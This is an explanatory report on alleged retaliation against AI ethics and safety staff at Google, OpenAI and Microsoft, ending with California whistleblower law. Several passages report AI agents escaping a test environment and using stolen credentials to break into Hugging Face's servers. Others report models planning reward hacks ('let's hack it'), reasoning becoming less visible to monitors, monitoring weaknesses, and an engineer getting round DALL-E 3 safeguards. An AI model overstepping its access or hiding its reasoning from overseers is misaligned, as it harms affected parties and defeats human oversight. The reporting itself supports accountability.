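Google said that Mitchell had broken its code of conduct and security policies several times, including by "exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees" (Axios, *Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). Mitchell announced her dismissal with just the words "I'm fired" and did not answer Reuters' request for comment (Dave and Dastin, *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*, 2021), so much less was publicly known about her side of the case than about Gebru's at the time. She and Google agreed that it had suspended her access for weeks before dismissing her. Google did not publish a list of the files, so outsiders cannot tell whether she took trade secrets or mostly emails about how managers had treated her colleague.

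Someone collecting evidence of discrimination at work will probably have to copy confidential emails, some of which will contain other people's personal details. Google's description fits that conduct as well as it fits a serious security breach. But a rule against sending employees' private data outside the company is reasonable, and Google would have had grounds to enforce it against someone who had never criticised anyone.

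The dismissal left the Ethical AI team without either of its leaders. Google had just put Marian Croak, a senior engineer, in charge of a new centre for responsible AI. The day before it dismissed Mitchell, the company had told staff that it would change its policies on diversity and research, according to Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader*. Samy Bengio, a senior AI scientist at Google, resigned after the two departures and joined Apple in May, according to NDTV's *Margaret Mitchell*. No court has ruled on either woman's case. Satrajit Chatterjee, a Google researcher dismissed in 2022 after he challenged a colleague's paper, did sue the company.

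### Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov

In April 2024 Woo and Palazzolo, reporters at The Information, reported that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers for allegedly leaking information. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than humans. Pavel Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on safety. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation. It was not clear at first what either man was supposed to have leaked.

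Aschenbrenner gave his account in June, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that in 2023 he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its models' weights or its main algorithmic secrets. He later shared the memo with members of the board. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he then received a formal warning from the human resources department. He said that the board had pressed the company's leaders about security, and that the leaders were unhappy with him for involving the board.

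Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a different document. He had written down ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need as it approached artificial general intelligence, and had sent them to three outside researchers for comment. He denied that the document contained sensitive information and said that asking outsiders for feedback like this was normal at the company. He also said that a lawyer had questioned him about his views on AI progress. NDTV quoted him as telling Patel that, when OpenAI dismissed him, it was "very made explicit that the security memo was a major reason". In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi noted another possible source of friction from the interview. Aschenbrenner had refused to sign the letter, signed by most of the staff, that called on the directors to resign after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023.

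An OpenAI spokeswoman said in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, and that they had not led to his departure. She said the company disagreed with many of his later claims, including his description of its security. Both sides accept that Aschenbrenner complained about security and that OpenAI then dismissed him, and he agrees that he sent a document outside the company. They disagree about whether the document was sensitive and whether the memo contributed to his dismissal.

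If a manager told him that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal, the case for retaliation, in the ordinary sense of the word, is nearly complete. But the evidence for this is his own recollection, and Zvi warned at the time that it was one side of the story. OpenAI can cite the earlier warning as proof that it followed normal disciplinary steps. If it gave him that warning for taking a security problem to the board, though, the warning was itself retaliation and can't justify the dismissal.

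Much less is public about Izmailov, and reports of his dismissal do not connect it with criticism of OpenAI. Aschenbrenner published a widely read essay on the future of AI two months after losing his job, and by October 2025 he was running a hedge fund of about $1.5 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Being dismissed did not silence him, though an employee with fewer prospects could hardly count on the same result.

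### Pressure on people who were not dismissed

Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board but was never an employee, so retaliation law would not have applied to her. In October 2023 she and two colleagues at a Georgetown University research centre published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about how governments and companies signal what they mean to do. It compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. The launch of ChatGPT had encouraged other companies to hurry, while Anthropic had delayed releasing its chatbot.

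Altman reportedly told Helen Toner, an OpenAI director, that her paper criticizing the company would harm it while a federal regulator was investigating it, and then tried to get her removed from the board. Toner defended the paper as academic work and later said that Altman had lied to other directors to push her out. A person familiar with his thinking told the New Yorker that he had acted clumsily but had not manipulated anyone. Both sides therefore agree that he wanted her removed after the paper was published, but disagree about his methods. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, he returned within days, and Toner gave up her seat. In March 2024, an inquiry commissioned by the new board cleared him to remain. The episode shows that Altman was willing to act against a critic on the board. It is weaker evidence about how OpenAI treats employees, because a chief executive can reasonably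 expect a director to raise complaints in private first.

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, found in late 2023 that he could get around the safeguards on DALL-E 3, the OpenAI image generator that Microsoft used in its own product, Copilot Designer. According to the whistleblower-support group AIWI, prompts about abortion rights could produce demons and monsters, and prompts about car accidents could produce sexualised images of women. Jones reported the problem to Microsoft, which told him to take it to OpenAI. He did and, by his account, got no reply.

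On 14 December Jones published a letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3 until it was fixed, and told Microsoft that he had done so. His manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department had "demanded that I delete the post, which I reluctantly did", as he wrote in a later letter quoted by Fortune (2024). Jones says he never received the explanation he expected. He then contacted politicians and Washington state's attorney general, and in March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection.

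Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns under its policies and had internal channels for reporting safety problems. OpenAI said the technique Jones had reported did not bypass its safety systems. Jones accepted that ChatGPT users would not see the same images, because OpenAI had put extra safeguards on its own product. This strengthened his complaint against Microsoft, since it suggested the faults could be fixed. Within days of his March letters, CNBC found that Microsoft had begun to block some of the prompts he had complained about.

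Jones kept his job throughout, but Microsoft's legal department put pressure on him by ordering him to delete a post after he had tried the channel the company recommended. Microsoft had a legitimate interest in keeping the details of the technique private, though asking him to remove those details would have protected it equally well.

### Protests over military and Israeli government contracts

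The largest group of dismissals arose from a dispute over Project Nimbus and had little to do with safety research. Google and Amazon won this $1.2 billion contract in 2021 to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Some Google employees objected that Israel's armed forces would use the technology in the occupied territories and, from October 2023, in the war in Gaza. They also complained that Google tolerated harassment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff. Google denies that the contract supports lethal operations.

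On 16 April 2024 employees held sit-ins at several Google offices. In Sunnyvale, California, more than a dozen went to the floor where Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, had his office, and some taped a banner inside his office window. According to the judge's account, reported by Legal Newsline, security staff cancelled the protesters' access and asked them to move to a common area, and about ten left. Five stayed and read out their demands on a livestream. Around 3.30 p.m. security told them they were on administrative leave and had to leave by 5.30. They refused again at 7 p.m., and police arrested them. Police also arrested four people in New York.

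Google dismissed at least 28 employees that month, according to HR Dive. In their complaint, the workers put the number dismissed or placed on leave at about 50, Claims Journal reported. Google cited breaches of its code of conduct and other policies, and in court it called the protests "disruptive". The employees described them as peaceful and non-disruptive, and said in their complaint that Google had also punished people for "perceived participation", according to National Review. Nobody disputes that the sit-ins took place or that some protesters refused orders to leave, but the two sides disagree about how disruptive the sit-ins were and whether everyone dismissed had taken part.

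The workers filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board on 29 April 2024 (NLRB, *Google, LLC*, 2024), and the case was still open in September 2025. That month a federal judge let a separate lawsuit continue under Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work, without deciding who would win. According to HR Dive, she held that a court needed more facts before it could decide whether the protest was a reasonable way to oppose discrimination.

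In July 2026, a second judge allowed part of a suit by another protester, Skaf, who had worked at Google for fifteen years and whose job ended the day after the sit-ins. Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* (2026) reproduced the judge's summary of her allegations. She says that in December 2023 she reported an internal post declaring that "Israel will prevail", and that Google's moderators left it up. She says she then posted a Palestinian flag with the same slogan about Palestine, and that they removed it and temporarily banned her from the platform. The dates weaken the comparison, because the first post was apparently older than Google's October guidance to avoid the subject and hers was newer. In Britain, an AI engineer has also brought a claim against Google over an alleged dismissal for protesting (Booth, *AI engineer files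 legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal over protests*, 2026).

Microsoft employees campaigned against the company's contracts with Israel under the name No Azure for Apartheid, a reference to Microsoft's cloud service. O'Brien (2024) reported in *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza* that Microsoft dismissed two of them in October 2024, hours after they held an unauthorised vigil for Palestinians at its headquarters.

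In April 2025 two Microsoft employees, Ibtihal Aboussad and Vaniya Agrawal, interrupted the company's 50th anniversary celebration. Microsoft told The Jerusalem Post that it had dismissed one and the other had resigned, while the campaign said Microsoft had dismissed both (*Anti-Israel Microsoft employee fired after disrupting Microsoft anniversary event*). *Microsoft workers say they've been fired after 50th anniversary protest* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Agrawal had already given notice when Microsoft told her to leave five days early. In May the company dismissed Joe Lopez, who had interrupted a speech at its developer conference. According to The Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company's ties to Israel*, it dismissed four more people in August after protests on its premises, including two who had joined a sit-in at the office of its president.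 That makes six dismissals in 2025, or seven counting Agrawal.

Microsoft said that it was punishing disruption and breaches of policy, and that employees had other ways to raise concerns. The campaign said the company was trying to frighten its members and accused it of blocking internal emails that mentioned Gaza. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft acknowledged in May 2025 that it had sold AI services to the Israeli military, but said it had found no evidence that anyone had used them to harm people in Gaza. In September, after the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing intercepted phone calls on Azure, Microsoft cut off some services to part of Israel's defence ministry. The protesters had been right that the contracts deserved closer examination, though this doesn't settle whether Microsoft could dismiss people for occupying an office.

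The only known opinion from the labour board (NLRB) concerns the 2024 vigil. In July 2026, lawyers in the board's Division of Advice, which guides its regional offices, concluded in *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190* (2026) that the dismissals were lawful. Federal labour law protects employees who act together to try to improve their own working lives ("mutual aid or protection"). The vigil's purposes were to end the contracts, draw attention to Gaza and raise money for relief. The invitation linked to a page that linked to an older petition, which included a demand about the safety of Palestinian and Muslim staff, but the lawyers considered that connection too remote.

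They also found too little evidence of pretext. The employee who brought the charge had helped launch the petition months earlier and had written a long series of messages about the war, but Microsoft had not punished the employee for the petition or for most of the messages. Security staff had repeatedly asked the organisers to move to public land nearby. Decker (2026) pointed out that the opinion does not bind the board. A labour lawyer quoted in McCarter & English's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest* said that a board under another administration could decide differently.

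### How a protest differs from a safety report

Safety researchers and protesters may both think their employer is doing something dangerous, but employers usually object to their actions for different reasons. A researcher who reports a safety problem gives new information, such as a test result or a security weakness, to someone who can act on it. The employer usually objects that the information was confidential, and an outsider usually has to see the document to check an alleged leak. Protesters generally use facts that are already public to put pressure on the company over a business decision. The employer objects to the time, place and disruption of the protest, which witnesses and cameras can confirm, so an outsider can often check the stated reason for a dismissal.

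The distinction between a safety report and a protest isn't always clear. In 2021 Skaf asked inside Google whether Project Nimbus was consistent with the company's AI Principles, which then ruled out technology whose main purpose was to injure people. Her question was close to a safety report. She alleges that Google informally flagged her for it but did not officially reprimand her. She lost her job after the 2024 sit-in, which was a protest.

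The Microsoft opinion could also limit legal protection for safety staff. It relied on earlier decisions that labour law does not protect attempts to influence a company's product or general direction. Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest?* (2026) concluded that, to be protected, a protest must have a real workplace demand among its aims. Researchers who walked out to delay the release of a dangerous model would be trying to influence a product, so they would probably have no more protection than the organisers of the vigil unless they were also seeking something for themselves as employees.

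### Comparing the cases

In all of these disputes the company knew about the criticism, which was addressed to its managers or published. The order of events also does little to show whether the criticism led to the dismissal. Google dismissed Mitchell weeks after she criticised it, but also weeks after it detected her copying files. At Microsoft the vigil was both the criticism and the alleged offence, so a dismissal the same day fits either explanation.

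The companies' reasons vary in precision. Microsoft named an event, a location and a series of instructions that the organisers had ignored. Google named categories of documents in Mitchell's case without identifying any, and OpenAI publicly accused Aschenbrenner of very little; he explained the alleged leak himself. Gebru's case is unusual because Kacholia wrote that her email criticising the company was a reason to end her job immediately. Few employees who allege retaliation have such direct evidence, although her email also contained advice to colleagues that a manager might legitimately object to.

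Public evidence of whether others escaped punishment for the same conduct exists for only some of the cases. The evidence favours Microsoft over the 2024 vigil, because the company had taken no action against the same campaigner while the protest was limited to petitions and messages. It counts somewhat against Google over Gebru's paper, if Le Roux's experience of review was typical. There is no public comparison for Mitchell's case.

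Aschenbrenner's case depends more than any other on whether OpenAI punished other employees for similar conduct, because he says that sending drafts to outsiders for comment was normal there. OpenAI dismissed Izmailov at the same time on a similar allegation, and he is not known to have criticised the company. His dismissal might help OpenAI's case, but only if he had shared something comparable, and the company has never said what he shared.

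## OpenAI's dismissals in 2026

At the start of 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Its stated reason was sex discrimination. On or shortly before 1 October, the company dismissed three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. They published a letter answering the accusations a week later. OpenAI had made a similar accusation in 2024, when it dismissed Aschenbrenner over a document he had sent to outsiders.

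### The three researchers and their work

Korbak wrote his doctoral thesis on using rewards to train language models to behave as intended, and worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI. Balesni co-founded Apollo Research in 2023. Wang interned at OpenAI in 2019 and later led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. She returned to OpenAI in 2025 to help run its work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing", later popularized by the Pacing the Frontier petition, which 394 OpenAI employees signed.

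Before they joined OpenAI, all three had helped start a 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, and Korbak and Balesni were its lead authors. A reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Monitorability is how well a person or a second model can tell from those steps what the model is really doing, including when it plans to cheat.

Models often state such plans openly. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *奥特曼开掉3人，OpenAI又出大事了* (2026), the paper reported that they wrote phrases such as "let's hack it" in their working notes. The paper's title called the opportunity to monitor these notes "fragile", because a change in how companies build or train models could remove it.

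By September 2026, OpenAI's new model, Astra, seemed to be doing less of its reasoning in visible text, according to safety researchers cited in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-authored the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. Korbak was looking for the cause of the decline, and Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable.

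OpenAI's leaders publicly agreed with much of this. Korbak and colleagues quoted Pachocki as calling monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators continuing access to the company, similar to an employee's. This makes it less likely that OpenAI dismissed the three just for their opinions. A more plausible accusation is that it objected to how far they went in working with outsiders on the problem. Balesni says he lost his job for "speaking too much to third-party safety organisations".

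### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR to investigate and made Korbak its technical contact. Balesni also worked on the investigation.

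The Wall Street Journal later published an account of how this work led to the dismissals. According to a summary in Punto Informatico's *OpenAI*, OpenAI limited METR's access to information, and METR took on an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, to speed up its analysis of the agents' logs. Greenblatt had been chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Korbak communicated with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

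METR published its report on 26 August. Members of Congress had already asked OpenAI for information about the break-in, and the company referred them to the assessments by METR and Redwood, according to a follow-up letter from Rep. Greg Casar's office. About a month before it dismissed Korbak, OpenAI was thus citing the investigation he had supported as evidence of its openness.

### The Astra article and the search for a leak

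On 1 September The Information reported that the technique behind Astra improved the model's performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak and began an investigation. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the security team called Korbak, Wang and Balesni into meetings that month, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their Signal chats. California law generally forbids employers to ask for workers' personal messages but makes an exception for investigations of suspected misconduct, so the request was not necessarily improper.

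The investigators found that some of the three had exchanged self-deleting messages with Greenblatt. OpenAI reportedly believed that Greenblatt had obtained details of Astra from the researchers and passed them to The Information. Greenblatt said that Korbak and Balesni had given him no sensitive information and that he had given none to The Information.

Korbak and colleagues also denied being the source and said they did not know who was. They argued that they had no motive, because the article had damaged their attempt to get companies to agree on limits to designs that nobody can monitor. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since someone who wanted to stop such a design might have thought that publicity would help.

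OpenAI has not repeated the suspicion in its public statements. It accuses the three of mishandling sensitive information, which could mean something much less serious than leaking it to a reporter. Investigators who read several people's private messages to find a leaker may well find some other breach of the rules, whether or not they find the leaker.

How OpenAI chose whom to question therefore matters. Safety researchers who regularly talk to outsiders are obvious suspects when a safety story leaks. If the company examined only their phones, it would have found only their breaches, even if many other employees had broken the same rule. It could then have enforced the rule honestly against everyone it caught and still punished mainly people who worked with outside safety groups.

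### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI said in its first public statement, on 1 October, that the three researchers had violated its procedures for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Journal's sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). The information reportedly included part of OpenAI's infrastructure architecture.

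OpenAI responded to the researchers' letter on 9 October. It said that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called the conduct a "breach of trust" and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It added that its work depended on a high level of trust, according to ABC News.

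OpenAI also sent its staff a memo. The company told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three employees, including several violations. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

These statements are consistent with each other but contain little that can be checked. OpenAI has not publicly identified the policies, the information or its recipients, or said how many violations each person committed. A "pattern" across three employees could mean that each broke the rules repeatedly, or that each broke them once and the company counted the violations together.

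OpenAI had a reason to be vague in public, because describing confidential information to prove that someone leaked it would disclose it again. But the three say they never received a written explanation of which information they had mishandled. If that is true, it counts against OpenAI more than its vagueness with the press does.

OpenAI did have reason to worry about its secrets. Somebody had apparently told The Information about an unreleased technique, and the dismissals came shortly after an OpenAI engineer was arrested for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. A company in that position would probably enforce its rules more strictly than it had a few months earlier. That would explain why OpenAI dismissed people for conduct that managers had once tolerated, but it would also mean that the employees had a right to hear about the change first.

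### Korbak's communication with METR

Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building. Korbak said that OpenAI gave him its reason only in conversation, citing the way he had communicated with METR. He wrote that talking to METR was his job.

The Journal's reporting suggests how both his account and what OpenAI told Forlini could be accurate, though they seem to conflict because the company did not mention METR. Greenblatt was working for METR when Korbak messaged him on Signal, so "the way" Korbak communicated with METR may mean the disappearing messages. OpenAI may regard those as a breach of its information rules unrelated to METR's inquiry.

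Korbak's job required him to give METR some non-public information, because METR was analysing the agents' internal logs. Proof that he shared such information would not be enough to show misconduct. OpenAI would have to show that he shared more than it had approved or used a channel it had forbidden.

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time", and that Korbak had tried to follow them "as they then stood". OpenAI says its policies were clear. Both accounts could be true if the company had a clear general rule about confidential information but no settled procedure for this investigation. In that case, a reasonable employee could have thought the special assignment took priority over the general rule.

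OpenAI's strongest argument concerns the disappearing messages. An employer that restricts what an outside investigator may see needs to be able to check what the investigator received, which it cannot do if the messages are gone. It may also have a legal duty to preserve evidence when a lawsuit is likely, as one might be after its agents have broken into another company's servers. But people who handle secrets often set messages to disappear so that someone who steals a phone learns less. Using the feature is not in itself evidence that Korbak revealed anything improper.

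The deleted messages could also have helped Korbak prove that he was careful. The remaining evidence includes OpenAI's agreement with METR, OpenAI's written instructions to Korbak and METR's records of what it received. Whether OpenAI had approved Greenblatt's role also matters. If it had, he was one of the people Korbak was supposed to help. If METR had taken him on without telling OpenAI, OpenAI would have a better reason to object, although METR would be partly at fault.

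### Balesni's proposal

The dispute over Balesni began with an article by Greenblatt urging AI companies not to adopt designs that make models harder to monitor. Balesni posted a link to it on OpenAI's internal Slack and then sent the company's executives a similar proposal. According to Punto Informatico's summary of the Journal's findings, he later shared the proposal with Greenblatt, after getting OpenAI's permission and removing all confidential information.

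Korbak and colleagues added that Balesni had discussed his work on cross-company commitments with board members and senior executives, and understood that senior people supported it. They said he had kept his managers informed and had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

Balesni's defence is easier to test than Korbak's because it depends on documents. An investigator could compare the version of the proposal that OpenAI approved with the one Greenblatt received. If they are the same, the proposal cannot justify the dismissal. If Balesni put back technical details, or sent the document before he had approval, OpenAI's accusation is much stronger. His messages asking for permission would show what he told his managers and whether they agreed to Greenblatt as a recipient.

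However, approving a document does not mean approving everything its author says about it. Greenblatt might have asked on Signal why the proposal ruled out a certain design, and an honest answer could have revealed that OpenAI was using that design. OpenAI reportedly objects to Balesni's disappearing messages as well as Korbak's, so it could still maintain that the chats broke its rules even if it lost the argument about the proposal.

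Balesni's work also involved a conflict between safety and secrecy. Companies cannot agree to avoid a design without discussing it in some detail, and asking rivals to give up a technique suggests to them that it works. OpenAI could sincerely support such an agreement and still want to control what its employees revealed during the negotiations. But managers who know about the negotiations and let them continue share responsibility for the risk of disclosure, so it would be unfair to blame only the employee who negotiated, unless he ignored the limits he was given.

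Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". His work gives a possible motive, because a binding commitment to monitorable models might have prevented OpenAI from using the design in Astra. But the same fact would also have made OpenAI worry about leaks from the people negotiating the commitment, so it does not show which concern led to the dismissal.

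### Wang and the executive's email

Wang said OpenAI told her it had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She agrees that she opened a sensitive message but says it was an accident. Her case apparently had nothing to do with METR or Signal.

According to the letter, OpenAI had given her access to the executive's email to help with recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not, and she could not remove it herself. Her email program mixed the executive's messages with her own without showing whose they were. She clicked on a sensitive one by mistake, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access. According to Punto Informatico's summary of the Journal's account, she had not told anyone what the email contained.

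OpenAI could confirm or disprove most of this from its own systems in an afternoon. IT tickets would show whether and when she had asked for the access to be removed. Mail logs would show how many of the executive's messages she had opened, and the timestamp on her message to the executive would show when she sent it. If the records match her account, dismissal was an extraordinary response to an error that IT could have prevented. If they show that she opened several sensitive messages over some weeks and reported only one, OpenAI's reference to a pattern would make sense.

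OpenAI's reason for dismissing her together with the other two is harder to see. One possible innocent explanation is that its security team found her access to the mailbox while checking who had had access to information about Astra. Another is that the company suspected the three of acting together. The letter mentions a rumour inside OpenAI about a shared "board-level memo". Korbak and colleagues said that nobody had raised it with them and that they believed it rested on a mistaken assumption. If the rumour influenced the decision, OpenAI dismissed them partly on an accusation they had no chance to answer. That would be unfair, but not by itself retaliation.

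### How strong the case for retaliation is

The three admit the conduct that apparently led to their dismissals but deny that it broke any rule. Korbak communicated closely with METR, Balesni sent edited material outside the company and Wang opened the email. Their managers knew their views on safety. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), the Hindustan Times' republication of the Journal's investigation, said the three had fought to keep AI systems' workings visible and open to outsiders.

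The order of events slightly favours OpenAI. The three had held these views for more than a year, but the company began to investigate them only after The Information's article appeared. That fits a leak inquiry better than a long-standing wish to be rid of critics, though the leak could have given OpenAI an opportunity to dismiss them. The article was also embarrassing because it publicised the problem that Korbak and Balesni were working on.

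The three employees describe their dismissals as abrupt. If OpenAI had known about a series of violations as they happened, it would normally have warned the employees after the first. But it could have discovered them all during its September investigation.

The most useful evidence would show how OpenAI treated other staff who communicated with METR or Redwood. If engineers on the Hugging Face investigation also used disappearing messages and kept their jobs, the company's explanation would be hard to believe. The explanation would be more credible if OpenAI also dismissed someone with no interest in safety policy for using them. But OpenAI can compare only the employees it has checked, and because personal phones are private, it may not know how common such messages were among the rest.

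Much of the published evidence comes from the researchers, who chose what to include. They wrote only that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond "the mandates of our jobs", but elsewhere they said outright that they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Since Korbak had to give METR internal material, this presumably means information he had no permission to share.

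On this evidence, retaliation in the ordinary sense against Korbak and Balesni is possible but unproven. If the records support Wang's account, it would show that OpenAI treated her harshly. It would be weaker evidence about the motive, because it does not connect the email with anything she had said about safety.

### What followed

Campaigners quickly took the researchers' side. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quoted one who contrasted Altman's call to slow AI development with the alleged dismissal of "the very people hired to keep us safe". Forlini described debate among OpenAI's staff and on social media. Wang told her former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next, "without being told why".

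Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including its Safety and Security Committee. They asked the company not to use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, and not to make models harder to monitor while safety depended on monitoring them. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would also help OpenAI, because it could then show that a dismissed employee had known what the company forbade.

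Their fear about METR has not come true in its simplest form. In October METR reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI, and in November OpenAI named METR as one of four organisations that would embed assessors in the company. OpenAI would be unlikely to have done this if it wanted to end outside scrutiny altogether. But it could accept official assessors and still want to stop its employees from talking to outsiders informally. Assessors who rely on employees' help will learn less if those employees are afraid to say too much.

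Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October and gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They asked what Korbak, Wang and Balesni had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The answers would supply much of the missing evidence, but a letter from individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to reply.

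Greg Casar, the Texas congressman who led the letter, had been pressing OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident since August. He had already complained in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) that the company's first reply was not open enough. The October letter cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in its 31 August reply to Casar.

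The two employees seem to have been right. On the day of the letter, OpenAI said it had replayed the incident with its new monitors, which flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. This does not show that OpenAI punished anyone for the warnings. Congress learned about the warnings from a newspaper, which shows why employees' access to people outside their own management matters. The lawmakers also wanted OpenAI to continue its pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

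The members of Congress called the three "apparent whistleblowers", a label that does not fit the researchers' own defence very well. A whistleblower usually reports something the employer wants to hide, whereas Korbak and Balesni say they did authorised work and revealed no secrets, and Wang says she opened an email by accident. The difference could matter in law, because California's SB 53 protects certain safety reports to managers and government authorities but does not list private evaluators such as METR among the recipients.

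### Ryan Beiermeister and ChatGPT's adult mode

Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice-president for product policy, and her team helped set the rules for what people could do with its products. She opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that she had told colleagues she worried about harm to users and doubted the company could keep the material away from teenagers. It also reported that OpenAI had dismissed her in early January, after a leave of absence.

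OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague. She called this "absolutely false", according to the radio station KFGO. The company also told the Journal that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised at work. Neither side disputes that she opposed the feature or that OpenAI dismissed her before it was released. They disagree about whether the discrimination occurred and whether it was the real reason for her dismissal.

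OpenAI's reason here is more specific than the one it gave in October, and different in kind. Safety researchers can mishandle information in the course of their work, but discrimination has no obvious connection with objecting to a product. If the complaint was invented or exaggerated, it was an unusually damaging pretext, because it would make other employers wary of her and her criticism of the company easier to dismiss. If it was true, OpenAI had a duty to the colleague to act on it, regardless of her objections to adult mode.

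The reported timing is weak evidence of retaliation, because objecting to risky product plans was part of her job. The leave of absence makes the sequence harder to interpret, since the events that led to her dismissal may have happened weeks before it. The date of the colleague's complaint would be more informative. If the complaint came before she began to oppose adult mode, retaliation would be much less likely.

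It would also help to know who made the complaint and who decided its outcome. If either was responsible for launching adult mode, they might have had a motive to remove an opponent of it, though a complainant with that motive could still have suffered discrimination. Notes from the investigation would show whether witnesses supported the complaint and whether Beiermeister had a chance to answer it.

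The company's personnel files should also show what happened to other managers who faced similar complaints. If they received training or a warning, dismissing Beiermeister would look like punishment for something else. If several colleagues argued against adult mode just as strongly and kept their jobs, her opposition becomes a less likely cause of her dismissal. OpenAI could not simply publish these files, because they contain private information about people who have accused no one in public. A court could examine them under a protective order, which limits who may see the evidence.

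## Retaliation claims in court

An employee who sues can ask a judge to make the employer hand over emails, personnel files and disciplinary records that could show whether its stated reason for a dismissal is true. But the employee usually has to persuade the judge first that the law protects what they reported. Many leading AI companies are based in California or employ many people there, so the dispute often depends on that state's whistleblower statute.

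### What an employee must prove in California

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code forbids employers to retaliate against an employee for reporting a violation of the law. According to the text on FindLaw, the employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a breach of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule, even if they are mistaken. The report must go to a government or law enforcement agency, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The section does not list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. It also protects testimony to a public body holding an inquiry.

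Parts of the section suit safety researchers well. It applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job, so a company cannot defeat a claim by arguing that it paid the researcher to find faults. It also covers an employer who acts because it believes an employee "may disclose" something, so dismissing someone before they report does not avoid the law.

The section has two large gaps for AI staff. It does not protect an employee who warns that a model is dangerous unless the danger involves breaking a law. It also does not apply when an employer acts against someone who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets. An AI company could cite that exception in almost any dispute over a technical document, though it would presumably have to show that the document contained a trade secret and that the employee had revealed it.

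Under Section 1102.6 of the *California Code, Labor Code*, as published by FindLaw, the employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that retaliation was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. The employer then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

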